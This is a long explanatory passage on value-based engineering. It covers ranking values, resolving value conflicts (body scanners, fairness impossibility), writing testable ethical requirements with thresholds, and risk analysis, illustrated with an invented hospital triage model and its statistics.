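In the telemedicine case, stakeholder representatives named 467 good and bad effects, which the analysts sorted into 14 core values with their qualities. After this sorting, executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values by their importance to the organisation. Spiekermann and Winkler want executives to take part mainly so that engineers don't fight over priorities during development. With the telemedicine start-up's chief executive, they moved pictures of the clusters around on a table and discussed what kind of company each order would produce.

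The standard gives seven criteria for the ranking, which Spiekermann and Winkler quote in full. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Stakeholders accept that the system benefits society and does no needless harm.
2. The organisation does not treat people as mere tools for its own ends.
3. Its leaders can answer for the priorities under their own personal maxims.
4. The organisation keeps to any ethical principles it has already declared.
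5. It can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
6. The system preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. The organisation takes existing ethical guidelines into account.

Most of the seven criteria are tests that a whole ranking passes or fails, so they can rule out a bad order but rarely help to choose between two decent ones. For example, the clinic could rank health above privacy or privacy above health and meet all seven. Spiekermann and Winkler use the second criterion to reject a service whose main purpose is to profit from selling customers' data. The sixth is useful because stakeholders may forget the environment, as the students in Vienna nearly always did.

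The order must also pass the check against law and human rights agreements, which in the clothes shop could move privacy up the list.

The leaders then sign a short public statement of the priorities, which Spiekermann calls an Ethical Policy Statement. Unlike a marketing slogan, she says, it concerns one product and is written before the product exists. The clinic's statement might read: "We put patients' health first and their privacy second, and we never sell what they tell us." The signatures show who made the choice. Spiekermann and Winkler recall that Volkswagen took months to establish who had decided to build software that falsified emissions figures. They also suggest that if nobody wants to sign a priority, the team should reconsider it.

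### Deciding not to build

Value-based engineering requires considering whether not to build the product at all. This matters because a ranking only puts values in order, and a system can serve its top-ranked value better than the others and still do too much harm.

The method does not specify a level of harm at which a company has to stop, and the executives who decide may have the most to gain from a launch. A team could reduce this problem by agreeing on stopping conditions before it has spent much of the budget. The clinic might decide in advance not to launch if, in trials, the service tells even one patient with symptoms of a heart attack to wait until morning.

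### Higher and lower values

When values conflict, value-based engineering follows Max Scheler's rule of choosing the higher value over the lower one. Scheler's signs of a higher value are that it lasts longer, satisfies people more deeply, depends less on the particular things that carry it, and has more worth in itself. People can also share it without dividing it, as they can with a work of art but not with a loaf of bread.

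Spiekermann and Winkler apply this to the telemedicine service. Doctors who recommend colleagues without bias show them respect, whereas a database of ratings makes referrals efficient. One can always ask what efficiency is good for, and in human relationships it is sometimes not good at all, but nobody doubts that respect is good in itself. They conclude that sacrificing respect for efficiency would promote the lower value.

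In medicine, though, efficiency often serves health. A faster referral, for example, may get a kidney patient treated before the damage becomes permanent. The conflict is then between respect and health, which are both good in themselves. Scheler ranked such values too, placing vital values, which include health, above pleasure but below spiritual values such as justice, knowledge and beauty, with the holy at the top. A hospital that followed this order strictly would have to put the beauty of its software above its patients' health.

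Another problem is that the order ranks kinds of value without accounting for how much of each is at stake. It gives the same answer whether a referral system slightly offends a few doctors or humiliates all of them, and whether the system saves patients an hour or a year.

### Balancing, minimum levels and weights

*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) distinguishes conflicts between values from disagreements between people. A lighter car uses less energy but has less room for safety features such as airbags, so safety and sustainability conflict even if everyone agrees about both. People may also disagree about whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means, or what it requires in a particular design.

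Designers who use value sensitive design treat conflicts between values as tensions and look for a balance that excludes no value. One of its methods, "value dams and flows", applies to features. A flow is a feature that most stakeholders want, and a dam is one that even a small group strongly opposes. Jessica Miller and colleagues used the method in 2007 on a company's platform for sharing program code. Users wanted to see how often others used a contribution, but some strongly objected to a log of who searched for what. The designers therefore counted uses without recording names.

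This method protects minorities from a majority that doesn't share their worries. But it also gives something close to a veto to any determined group, including residents who strongly oppose a fair ranking of housing applicants. Someone still has to judge which objections should carry that much weight.

Other methods compare whole designs. Suppose the clinic's team considers three designs and gives each a score out of ten for privacy and for health. The scores are invented:

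| Design | Privacy | Health | Total, equal weights | Total, health counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deletes each chat when it ends | 9 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| B: keeps every chat for nurses to search | 3 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| C: keeps chats for 30 days, for the patient's own nurse only | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

With equal weights, the team chooses A. If health counts double, the team chooses B. If the team instead requires at least 5 points for each value, only C passes, although no choice of weights would put C first. The outcome here therefore depends on the method, even though everyone agrees on the scores.

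Using weights means treating a point of health as worth a fixed number of points of privacy. Philosophers call values incommensurable if they have no common unit, and many doubt that privacy and health have one. Still, weights make the team's judgement explicit. In the example, B overtakes A when health counts more than 1.2 times as much as privacy, so the team can see that a small change in the weights would reverse the decision.

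Minimum levels don't require an exchange rate, and they stop a company from making up for terrible privacy with excellent health. But a minimum of 7 would exclude all three designs, and a minimum of 3 would admit them all, so the team would still have to choose. Whoever sets the level has to consider how much of the other value would be lost, so setting it already involves part of the trade-off.

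Van de Poel describes two ways to avoid choosing between conflicting values. The team can reinterpret a value, which he calls respecification. If privacy means secrecy, the clinic should store as little as possible. If it means control, patients can decide whether nurses may search their chats. If it means Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity", a nurse may read the chats, and much of the conflict with health disappears. A company could pick whichever meaning suits its plans, so the team should adopt a new meaning only if the people whose privacy is at stake accept it. The team can also look for a new design that avoids the original conflict, which Van de Poel calls innovation.

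### The airport body scanner

Spiekermann gives airport body scanners as an example of a conflict that innovation resolved. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sped up their introduction after someone tried to bomb an airliner on 25 December 2009. The scanners produced images of passengers' bodies, and an operator in another room checked the images for hidden objects. It seemed passengers had to give up privacy for security.

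In July 2011, TSA began installing software that interprets the scan automatically and marks anything suspicious on a generic outline of a person, so no operator has to look at the passenger's body. The conflict had depended on the assumption that a human must examine the image.

Settling the matter took a law as well as good design. In 2012, Congress required the software on all of TSA's scanners. According to TSA's *Rapiscan Backscatter Contract Terminated* (2013), the manufacturer Rapiscan could not produce it for its scanners even by the extended deadline of June 2013, so TSA ended the contract and Rapiscan had to remove them at its own expense. The law allowed extensions if the new software was not substantially as effective at screening. Congress thus combined a firm requirement for privacy with something like a minimum level for security.

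The redesign also had drawbacks. The US Government Accountability Office's report *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) found that in laboratory tests the software raised more false alarms than human operators had. The rate was higher for passengers who were overweight or obese and for those wearing turbans or wigs. Because an officer pats down passengers after an alarm, a Sikh traveller might avoid having a stranger see an image of his body but still be searched by hand.

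GAO's *Aviation Security* (2022) reports similar concerns about the scanners and other screening practices. TSA officials at all four airports GAO visited, and all seven organisations it interviewed, said these practices could subject some passengers to extra checks more often, including transgender people, people with disabilities and those who wear religious headwear. TSA had not collected the data to show how often this happened. The redesign protected most passengers' privacy but probably left some groups with more than their share of the remaining intrusion.

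Spiekermann points out that the debate about privacy and security had overlooked other values. Passengers have to raise their hands as if surrendering, which she thinks conveys distrust and reduces their dignity and comfort. At least one European competitor then built a scanner that lets people keep their hands down. She also cites a 2015 news report that the TSA missed fake explosives and weapons in 96 per cent of covert tests. This makes it hard to say that the new scanners fully achieved both privacy and security. She gives no comparable figure for the older scanners, so the test result doesn't show that the privacy software weakened security.

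### Two measures of fairness that cannot both hold

Some conflicts between values are mathematical, so no design can remove them. Suppose a court uses a tool to predict which defendants will commit another crime. Of the 100 defendants in group A, 50 will reoffend, and of the 100 in group B, 20 will. These shares, 50 and 20 per cent, are the groups' base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
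| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who will reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Reoffenders the tool misses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Others the tool wrongly flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The tool looks fair to a judge, because a flag is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups. It looks unfair to people who will not reoffend, because those in group A are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B. The developer could raise group B's rate of wrongful flags to 20 per cent, the same as group A's, by wrongly flagging 16 people instead of 4. But then only 16 of the 32 flags in group B would be right, so a flag would mean an 80 per cent risk of reoffending in group A and a 50 per cent risk in group B.

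The general relationship follows from counting the people in each box:

wrongful flag rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of flags that are right, and m is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If v and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the wrongful flag rates must differ. The exceptions are trivial or unrealistic, such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives the same result from Bayes' rule, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits early versions from 2017 to Chouldechova and to Kleinberg and colleagues.

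The result explains how both sides could be right about the numbers in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants. Journalists at ProPublica criticised it because it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recounts that the company behind it replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same risk in each group.

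Removing information about group membership from the data does not resolve the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* shows that when base rates differ, removing this information completely, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that could help to predict the outcome. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution, in which the risk scores are calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions made from them have equal error rates. This helps a judge who reads the scores, but a "yes" still can't be equally reliable in both groups.

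Fairness measures can conflict without any conflict between values. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal rates of wrongful flags are not a measure of fairness. If that is right, a developer loses nothing of moral importance by giving them up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches the measure to the decision. It favours equal rates of wrongful flags for detention, where a false alarm means locking up someone who would not have offended. Equal rates of missed cases may matter more for a screening test that only leads to a second look, and calibration matters more for a score that a doctor reads.

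This is a good use of context, but a court may have both a judge who needs reliable scores and defendants who fear wrongful detention. The court can still reduce the harm from this conflict by changing what happens to flagged defendants. If they get help with housing and addiction instead of detention, the rates stay unequal, but a wrongful flag does much less harm.

### Whether values need to be traded off

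Spiekermann and Winkler say that value-based engineering does not pit core values against one another or treat them as trade-offs. Two years earlier, they had accepted that values sometimes contradict each other and that engineers then have to make a trade-off by ranking one higher. The earlier statement is more accurate, because a team that ranks two values is still making a trade-off when it chooses in advance which one will lose. If the team applies the ranking strictly, the smallest gain in the higher value outweighs any loss in the lower one.

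The claim makes more sense as advice on where to start. A team that begins by assuming that more privacy means less security may never look for the software that made the operators unnecessary. The team should first look for a design that serves both values, then set minimum levels, and use the ranking or explicit weights only for conflicts that remain.

Sometimes no argument settles which of two designs with different strengths is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal either, since a slight improvement to one would not make it the better choice. She thinks people can rationally commit to one option and so give themselves a reason to follow it. A signed statement of priorities could record such a commitment, as long as the organisation does not present its choice as the only right answer.

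### Who has the final say

Five of the seven criteria refer to the organisation or its leaders, and only one refers to stakeholders. Spiekermann and Winkler say that executives should not decide by "brute force" or without the true consent of the stakeholder representatives. However, their method requires leaders to be involved but only recommends stakeholders' consent. In the telemedicine case, the chief executive chose a different top value from the one the researchers had advised.

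Giving executives a large role makes sense because they control the budget, answer for the product, and may ignore a ranking they had no part in. Letting stakeholders negotiate the decision would not guarantee a fairer result because, as Van de Poel warns, a compromise may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect marginalised people and future generations. He suggests looking for what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on requirements while disagreeing about the values behind them. For example, a doctor who cares about accurate records and a patient who cares about control could both accept a rule that patients can see and correct what the service stores.

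Without such agreement, others can more easily accept an executive's decision if they can see what it overrode. Spiekermann and Winkler want the value register to record stakeholders' disagreements about value qualities and requirements. The clinic could also publish the disagreement about the ranking beside its signed statement: "The patients' representatives put privacy first, but we put health first for the following reasons."

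## Turning a value into a requirement that can be tested

A signed statement that health comes first and privacy second sets priorities, but engineers still don't know what to build and testers don't know what to measure. In value-based engineering, the team therefore works out what each core value means, writes ethical value requirements for its value qualities, and sets a threshold for each requirement.

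### Completing what stakeholders said

In the telemedicine case, stakeholder representatives described privacy as control over health data, data security and anonymity. Spiekermann and Winkler consider this incomplete, so they add a conceptual analysis, in which the team looks up how law and philosophy understand the value. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, adds further qualities: patients can see their data and move them to another provider, the data are accurate, and the company has a legitimate ground for any further use.

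This works best for values that legislators have already dealt with. Stakeholders in the same case also worried about patience and the human touch in medicine, which no regulation spells out. A register can then have seven careful entries under privacy and one vague line under human touch, and developers will tend to build the requirements that are spelled out.

Van de Poel distinguishes conceptualisation from specification. Conceptualisation clarifies what a value means and hardly depends on the setting, while specification translates the value into norms and requirements for a particular design. The clinic is conceptualising when it chooses whether to treat privacy as secrecy, control or contextual integrity. If it chooses control, the specification then requires a database that records each patient's decisions about sharing and a screen for revising them.

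The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) quotes Helen Nissenbaum's example of how the word "privacy" can lead to opposite defaults. Designers of a hospital record system might protect privacy by restricting each data field to authorised staff. A philosophical critic might reply that privacy means control over information about oneself, so only the patient should have access by default.

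Experts' interpretations can also differ from what people meant. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues object in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (2026) that designers usually interpret values on stakeholders' behalf, and want stakeholders to say what the values mean. A team can partly combine the two approaches by taking the completed list back to the patients and asking which entries they recognise and which they would word differently.

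### Ethical value requirements and thresholds

Spiekermann and Winkler think that engineers can build only "value dispositions" into a system, not core values or value qualities. Value dispositions are characteristics that make it possible for a value to appear when people use the system. Encryption, for example, is a disposition that helps to keep data confidential, and confidentiality is a quality of security. Spiekermann and Winkler call the ethical value requirement the "bridge" that connects dispositions to core values and their qualities.

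One quality can need several requirements. For informed consent in the telemedicine service, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest four:

1. The company describes meaningfully and comprehensively what it does with personal data.
2. It obtains consent that is truly voluntary.
3. Patients can easily find a way to decline.
4. Measures keep patients from agreeing to something they do not understand.

A tester could not yet check any of these requirements, because people can disagree about what "easily" or "truly voluntary" means. The team therefore adds thresholds. As invented examples, the threshold for the third requirement might be that declining takes no more taps than agreeing, and for the fourth, that nine out of ten patients without legal training can correctly say, after reading the text, who will see their data. Spiekermann and Winkler also allow teams to qualify a requirement with adjectives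 alone, such as "comprehensible for laypeople". That helps a designer, but two testers could still disagree about whether the same screen meets the requirement.

Without a threshold, a company can formally meet a requirement without achieving its purpose. Spiekermann and Winkler complain that many European firms inform customers through long legal texts that laypeople can hardly understand, or cover half the screen with a form that stays until the user agrees. These firms can still report that they obtain consent. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore want an organisation to agree on minimum standards with its stakeholders, because otherwise someone may later do as little as possible.

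The team records the requirement and its threshold in the value register, along with the names of those who took part and signed off, so that project managers and auditors can later see what the team was trying to achieve. A team can also work backwards from a finished system. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) uses value-based engineering to analyse conversations with an existing career-counselling chatbot and trace harm to values back to concrete characteristics of the system.

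### Requirements that software cannot meet

The telemedicine start-up's chief executive chose equality as the top value, so that every patient could reach a good specialist regardless of money or insurance. The team derived five ethical value requirements from the qualities of equality. None was technical, so the company could act on all of them at once without defining any features.

Software teams easily lose organisational requirements because they usually keep requirements in a list of programming tasks. A tester who runs the program cannot find out whether a kidney specialist accepts uninsured patients, so somebody has to phone the specialists and ask. An organisational requirement therefore needs a responsible manager, a budget and a date, as well as a threshold such as "at least three specialists in each region accept uninsured patients".

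Before writing the requirements, the analysts in the telemedicine case dropped any value quality that the start-up could not enforce through organisational or technical measures. This avoids promises nobody can keep, but a company may give up on a quality too early. For instance, it cannot make patients honest, but it could require a second call before issuing a long sick note. Keeping dropped qualities in the register, with the reason for dropping them, would let stakeholders challenge the decision.

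### The values hierarchy

In 2013, van de Poel proposed a values hierarchy with three basic levels: values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm states what it means to respect or strive for a value in a given setting. Each lower level serves the one above it. Designers can work down from a value by specifying each level, or start from an existing requirement and ask what it is for.

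In one of his examples, housing for hens, the value is animal welfare and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The Delft Design for Values Institute reports the resulting design requirements as at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area. An inspector can check both with a tape measure. But 450 square centimetres is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and many people would deny that this is enough space for a hen. Asking "for the sake of what?" exposes the problem, because anyone can compare the answer, "enough living space", with the figure.

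The institute's blog post criticises the diagram for omitting conceptualisation and proposes a fourth level for it. For example, the norms may concern injury and disease if welfare means freedom from pain, but hens will need somewhere to scratch and nest if it means that animals can behave naturally. After Van de Poel's lecture, an audience member asked whether a designer who cares about welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel accepted that the question matters morally but said that his approach does not cover it. Value-based engineering covers it by requiring a company to consider not building the product.

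The hierarchy's advantage is that its middle level consists of norms. A norm states what somebody ought to do, so people can argue about it directly, whereas a value quality such as "inclusion" describes how a value shows itself. Van de Poel suggested having different stakeholders fill in the hierarchy to see whether they disagree about the meaning of a value, a norm or a requirement. However, its basic form doesn't include who is responsible or what could go wrong, and a team needs to know both once it starts building.

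Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) use more levels: values, principles, criteria, indicators (questions) and observables (the possible answers). Their scheme extends an earlier model by Hallensleben and colleagues. In that model, for example, the value of transparency leads to a criterion about documentation, and then to the question of whether anyone has documented the system's characteristics. The earlier model allows up to seven graded answers, so an evaluator can record partial success. Martin and colleagues tried their version on a robot that investigates radiological hazards and on face-swapping software. They expect teams to need different indicators in different settings.

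### Gain events and loss events

Renata and Giancarlo Guizzardi and their colleagues start from fixed ethical principles and try to define them precisely enough for engineers. They use an ontology, which in computing is an explicit account of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. Guizzardi and Guizzardi, in *Ontology-Based Requirements Engineering* (2024), analyse four principles from an existing framework for AI ethics and illustrate them with a driverless car:

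| Principle | What the requirement has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence (doing good) | Let the system create gain events, which help a stakeholder's intentions | The car chooses the quicker route |
| Nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) | Make the system prevent loss events, which hurt a stakeholder's intentions | The car keeps enough distance while overtaking |
| Autonomy | Set the system's duties and permissions when people delegate decisions to it | The car may not change the destination unless the passenger asks |
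| Explicability | Make visible the options, the choice and the criteria behind it | The car explains why it chose a route |

The value "do good" gives an analyst few questions to ask. With the ontology, the analyst can ask who the stakeholders are, what each intends, and which events would help or hurt them. The team can record the answers in whatever format it already uses, such as user stories. *An ontology-based approach to engineering ethicality requirements* (2023) uses the term "ethicality requirements" instead of "ethical requirements" because the system, not the requirement, should be ethical, just as a usability requirement calls for a usable system.

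The distinction between gain and loss can depend on whose intentions the analyst considers. Guizzardi and Guizzardi list stopping for a waiting pedestrian as beneficence. Stopping helps the pedestrian cross, but it also prevents a collision, which would make it nonmaleficence. A quicker route is a gain for the passenger but may be a loss for families on a quiet street. An analyst who considers both the passenger and the families will at least notice the conflict.

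A deeper problem is that the definitions cover whatever stakeholders intend, even if they shouldn't intend it. Under them, residents who want to keep a religious minority out of their housing association would suffer a "loss event" when a family from that minority moved in. The ontology helps describe such a case, but the team needs other grounds for deciding it.

Some of the examples also need thresholds. "The car shall adopt a defensive driving behavior" is no easier to test than "truly voluntary". The 2023 article compared the driverless-car requirements with those from a similar case and checked the method's coverage against the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI. In 2024, Guizzardi and Guizzardi still hoped to evaluate the method on real cases and had not yet analysed justice, the principle most relevant to the next example.

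### An invented example: equal care in a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to help with triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. The model suggests an urgency category based on a nurse's notes. Patients who do not speak the staff's language well worry that the model will underrate the urgency of their cases, and the hospital names equal care as a core value. This example and its figures are invented.

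The team first asks what equal care means. It cannot mean the same waiting time for everyone, since triage exists to treat some people sooner. The team settles on the idea that equally urgent patients should have the same chance of prompt treatment, and writes these entries:

| Number | Entry | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core value: equal care | |
| 1.1 | Value quality: staff recognise an emergency whatever language the patient speaks | |
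| 1.1.1 | The model misses at most 5% of urgent cases, and the rates for the two language groups differ by at most 2 percentage points | Developers and the head of the emergency department |
| 1.1.2 | A nurse can reach an interpreter within five minutes, day and night | Hospital management |
| 1.1.3 | A nurse reassesses any patient who asks for it within ten minutes | Nursing management |

The first requirement needs definitions before anyone can test it. An urgent patient is one who needed treatment within ten minutes, according to two senior doctors who review the case later without seeing the model's suggestion. The model misses a case when it puts such a patient in a lower category. The two groups are patients who speak the staff's language well and those who do not. The risk analysis covers what could cause the model to exceed these limits.

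Only one of the three requirements concerns the model. The other two may contribute as much to equal care, because if the notes contain only "patient unwell", the model cannot use what the patient tried to say about her chest.

### What a trial with 200 patients can show

The hospital tries the model on 200 urgent patients, and it misses 10. That is exactly 5 per cent, so the model seems to pass. But another 200 patients would probably have produced a slightly different number. The hospital can express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent interval. If it repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true rate. A common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

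[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.05), n is the number of urgent patients (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from 2.7 to 9.0 per cent, so the model may be well within the hospital's limit or may miss nearly twice as many urgent patients as the limit allows. The model could have missed no more than 3 of the 200 for the whole interval to lie below 5 per cent.

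The trial gives much less evidence about the difference between the groups. Suppose 150 of the patients speak the staff's language well and 50 do not, and the model misses 7 in the first group and 3 in the second. The miss rates are 4.7 and 6 per cent, a difference of 1.3 points, which is within the limit of 2. But each patient in the group of 50 counts for 2 points, so one more miss there would have raised the difference to 3.3 points, and the model would have failed.

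The 95 per cent interval for the difference, calculated from the two groups' Wilson intervals, ranges from a rate 5 points lower in the smaller group to one about 12 points higher. The hospital therefore cannot verify the 2-point limit with this sample, and it would be wrong to report either that the model treats the groups equally or that it does not.

Enlarging the trial narrows the interval slowly. If the true rate is 5 per cent in both groups, the hospital needs about 900 urgent patients in each before the interval narrows to 2 points either side of the measured difference. Even then, the interval would fit within the limit only if the measured difference were almost zero. With about 2,500 in each group, the hospital would have an 80 per cent chance of confirming that the limit holds. If ten urgent patients a week come from the smaller group, reaching 2,500 would take almost five years.

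The hospital could pool its data with other hospitals that use the same model, if their patients and notes are similar. It could also loosen the limit to one it can verify, such as 10 points, but patients might reasonably find that unacceptable. A better choice is to keep the 2-point limit as the aim, publish the interval alongside the measured difference, and mark the requirement as unverified in the register. In the meantime, management can check within a few weeks whether nurses reach an interpreter in five minutes.

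The hospital should also record in the register what counts as passing. The model passed the first half of its requirement if only the measured rate has to be at or below 5 per cent, but failed if the whole interval has to be below 5 per cent. A developer and a patient may prefer different rules, so the hospital should choose one before it sees the results.

### Why the figures do not follow from the value

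A limit of 2 points cannot be deduced from "care should be equal" alone. The team could make the argument valid by adding the premise that care is equal enough when the rates differ by at most 2 points, but someone would still have to judge whether that premise is right.

Each level of the translation involves a judgement of this kind. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from the European farming technology project IoF2020, starts with autonomy, moves to a norm against steering users' decisions, and then to requirements such as always showing the different options with their pros and cons. It describes these steps as translation, not deduction. A designer could accept the norm but reject the requirement, for example because having to compare twelve options instead of three during a storm does not make a farmer freer.

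Engineers make similar judgements about safety. The textbook chapter *Designing for Values* gives the example of a principle that a bridge should hold five times its expected load. The value of safety does not determine the factor of five, and engineers can satisfy the principle with several different constructions. Safety requirements can also vary with the material, and Van de Poel notes that they are quite different for ships made of plastics and composites than for steel ships.

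This step requires judgement, but some answers are better than others. For the triage model, it makes sense to compare the limit with the share of urgent cases that nurses now miss. If they miss 12 per cent, a limit of 5 per cent would be a large improvement, but if they miss 3 per cent, the hospital would be accepting worse care. The team should also ask whether someone could meet the requirement and still violate the value, or respect the value and still fail the requirement. Formal rule languages, such as the one Silva Junior and colleagues use, can expose conflicts between written requirements, but they do not set limits such as the 5 per cent.

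### When the measure displaces the value

The hospital uses the missed-case rate as a proxy for equal care because it can count misses. Developers may meet the limit without improving anyone's care. The simplest way is to have the model mark every patient as urgent. It would then miss no urgent cases, and the difference between the groups would be zero, but the nurses would no longer know whom to treat first. The hospital therefore needs a second requirement that limits how many non-urgent patients the model marks as urgent.

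The limit on the difference also has a loophole, because a model can meet it by doing worse for one group. Suppose a model misses 2 per cent of urgent cases among patients who speak the staff's language well and 5 per cent among the others. The difference is one point over the limit, so the model fails. If a new version misses 4 and 5 per cent, it passes, although more patients are in danger and nobody is better off. The hospital could prevent this by requiring that no new version raise the rate of missed cases for either group.

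Some failures never appear in the figures. If a patient cannot explain her chest pain and the notes say only that she feels unwell, the two reviewing doctors may also conclude that her case was not urgent. She is then left out of the count of urgent patients, so the model's mistake is not counted either. Poor communication can therefore make the rates look equal for the people the requirement is meant to protect. To detect such mistakes, the hospital would have to follow up patients after they leave and see who comes back seriously ill.

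Herrmann and colleagues describe a similar gap in ordinary software quality. A team may simplify an interface to make it more accessible, but in doing so remove information that some users with particular needs depend on. The interface then scores better on usability while excluding the people it was supposed to help. Herrmann and colleagues want teams to state which interpretation of a value their metric measures, and to ask the people affected whether the system respects that value in practice. The hospital should therefore write "equal rates of missed urgent cases" in the register wherever it reports the figure, and keep "equal care" for the value. It should also interview patients who needed an interpreter, including those whom the model sorted correctly, since they may still feel that nobody listened to them.

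## Using risk analysis to derive system requirements

The hospital now has a limit on how many urgent patients its triage model may miss, but its developers still don't know what to build. In value-based engineering, the team identifies threats that could make the model exceed this limit and writes a control for each realistic one. The technical controls become system requirements.

Engineers have long used risk analysis to design for security, privacy and safety. Spiekermann and Winkler wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet extended the method to values in general. The threat to the confidentiality of health data is often a person, such as a thief or a curious employee, but the threats to equal care are mostly ordinary circumstances, such as a busy night shift. A team that looks only for attackers will miss these circumstances.

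Spiekermann and Winkler also expect developers to be more careful if they think of values as "being-at-risk". They report no test of this, but the roadmap experiment makes it plausible, since the students wrote down no harms until they were asked for them.

### Three paths to a control

Some requirements need far more analysis than others, so value-based engineering offers three paths.

On the organisational path, managers act directly. To keep the hospital's promise of an interpreter within five minutes, management signs a contract with a telephone interpreting service. Spiekermann and Winkler describe threat analysis only for the two technical paths, but the organisational path has risks too. For example, the service may have nobody who speaks Dari at three in the morning. Asking what could go wrong takes a few minutes and might lead management to hire a second service.

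The light technical path is for requirements whose failure would do limited harm. Developers keep their usual process and briefly ask what could defeat each requirement. Spiekermann and Winkler also recommend using personas, invented characters that stand in for real people during design, and including some that represent indirect stakeholders. For the telemedicine service, one persona would be a doctor who recommends specialists for the database. Developers would ask whether this doctor would want to stay anonymous or whether patients need to know who recommends whom. An obvious threat is that doctors recommend their friends. As a control, the service could list a specialist only after doctors from three unrelated practices have recommended them.

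A team takes the full path when a failure would break the law or violate human rights agreements, or when it could plausibly harm someone's life or health. Spiekermann and Winkler add cases in which a regulator demands an impact assessment. The telemedicine start-up had a financial reason as well, because European data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide income. The full path has four steps:

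1. The team sets a level of protection by asking what would happen to each group of stakeholders if the requirement failed.
2. It lists threats and judges which are realistic.
3. It compares possible controls and chooses ones that are strict enough for the level of protection.
4. It records the residual risk and monitors whether the controls work after launch.

The two accounts by Spiekermann and Winkler differ on how to assess the likelihood of threats. In 2020 they wrote that many threats to human and social values are hard to quantify, so a team need only judge whether a threat is realistic. In 2022 they wanted the team to examine the probability of threats and choose controls accordingly. A team can follow both by estimating likelihood where it has data and judging only whether the threat is realistic where it does not.

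The team has to choose between the light and full paths before it has done the analysis that would show how serious a failure could be. The service's recommendations of doctors, for example, seem to need only the light path until the team considers that the service could send a kidney patient to an incompetent specialist. A sensible rule is to switch to the full path as soon as a light analysis reveals a realistic threat to life or health.

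### Threats to the triage model

The hospital's limit on missed cases should follow the full path. If the model underestimates how urgently a patient with a heart attack or a blood infection needs care, she may die in the waiting room, so the team sets the highest level of protection. As before, the details and figures in this example are invented.

| | Sparse training data | Notes made without an interpreter | Drift over time |
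|---|---|---|---|
| What could happen | The model has learned little about patients who need an interpreter, who supplied 4% of the training records | The nurse writes "unwell" because she cannot understand the patient, and the model rates the case as minor | New groups of patients arrive, the hospital changes its forms, or the supplier updates the model |
| Likelihood | Already the case | Realistic, especially at night, but nobody knows how often | Almost certain within a few years, at an unknown date |
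| Weaker control | Warn nurses that the model is less reliable for these patients | Remind nurses to call an interpreter | Review the model once a year |
| Stronger control | Add records from other hospitals and test each language group before launch | Show no suggestion until the nurse records that an interpreter took part or that the patient needed none | Count missed cases every four weeks and suspend the model if there are too many |
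| Residual risk | Speakers of rare languages are still almost absent from the data | Nurses may tick the box without calling anyone | Some patients come to harm before the count reveals the problem |

The weaker controls all depend on busy people remembering something, so the stronger ones better fit the level of protection needed. The control for missing notes is now precise enough for a developer to build, and a tester can check it by trying to get a suggestion without filling in the field.

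That test would not reveal nurses who tick the box falsely. The hospital can look for them by comparing the ticks with the interpreting service's call log. If nurses recorded 40 conversations in a week and the log shows 25 calls, someone should find out what happened in the other 15. A bilingual colleague may have helped, or the nurses may have skipped the call because the control was too slow.

The control also means that the nurse has to sort the patient without the model while she waits for an interpreter. If the model is better at this than the nurses, the patients whom the control protects get the model's help last. The hospital should therefore measure how long these patients wait, and let a nurse treat a patient as urgent at any time without a suggestion from the model.

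For drift, the team can calculate part of the residual risk. Suppose ten urgent patients a week need an interpreter, and the hospital suspends the model if it misses five or more of them in four weeks. If the true miss rate is 5 per cent, this rule raises a false alarm in about 5 per cent of four-week periods. If the rate has doubled to 10 per cent, the rule detects the change in only 37 per cent of periods. Detection then takes about eleven weeks on average, in which the model misses about eleven of these patients instead of the five or six it would have missed at the original rate.

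A stricter rule that suspends the model after four misses would detect the change sooner, but it would raise a false alarm in about one period in seven. With either rule, the actual delay is longer, because doctors have to review the cases before anyone knows the model missed them. The register should therefore say "a doubled miss rate may go unnoticed for three months or more", since "drift: controlled" would mislead whoever signs the entry.

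A control that protects one value can threaten another. To compare the two language groups, the hospital has to record who needed an interpreter, and a list of those patients could interest immigration authorities. The team should ask the same questions about the new control, and might decide to keep only monthly totals once the doctors have finished their reviews.

### Why multiplying likelihood by severity misleads

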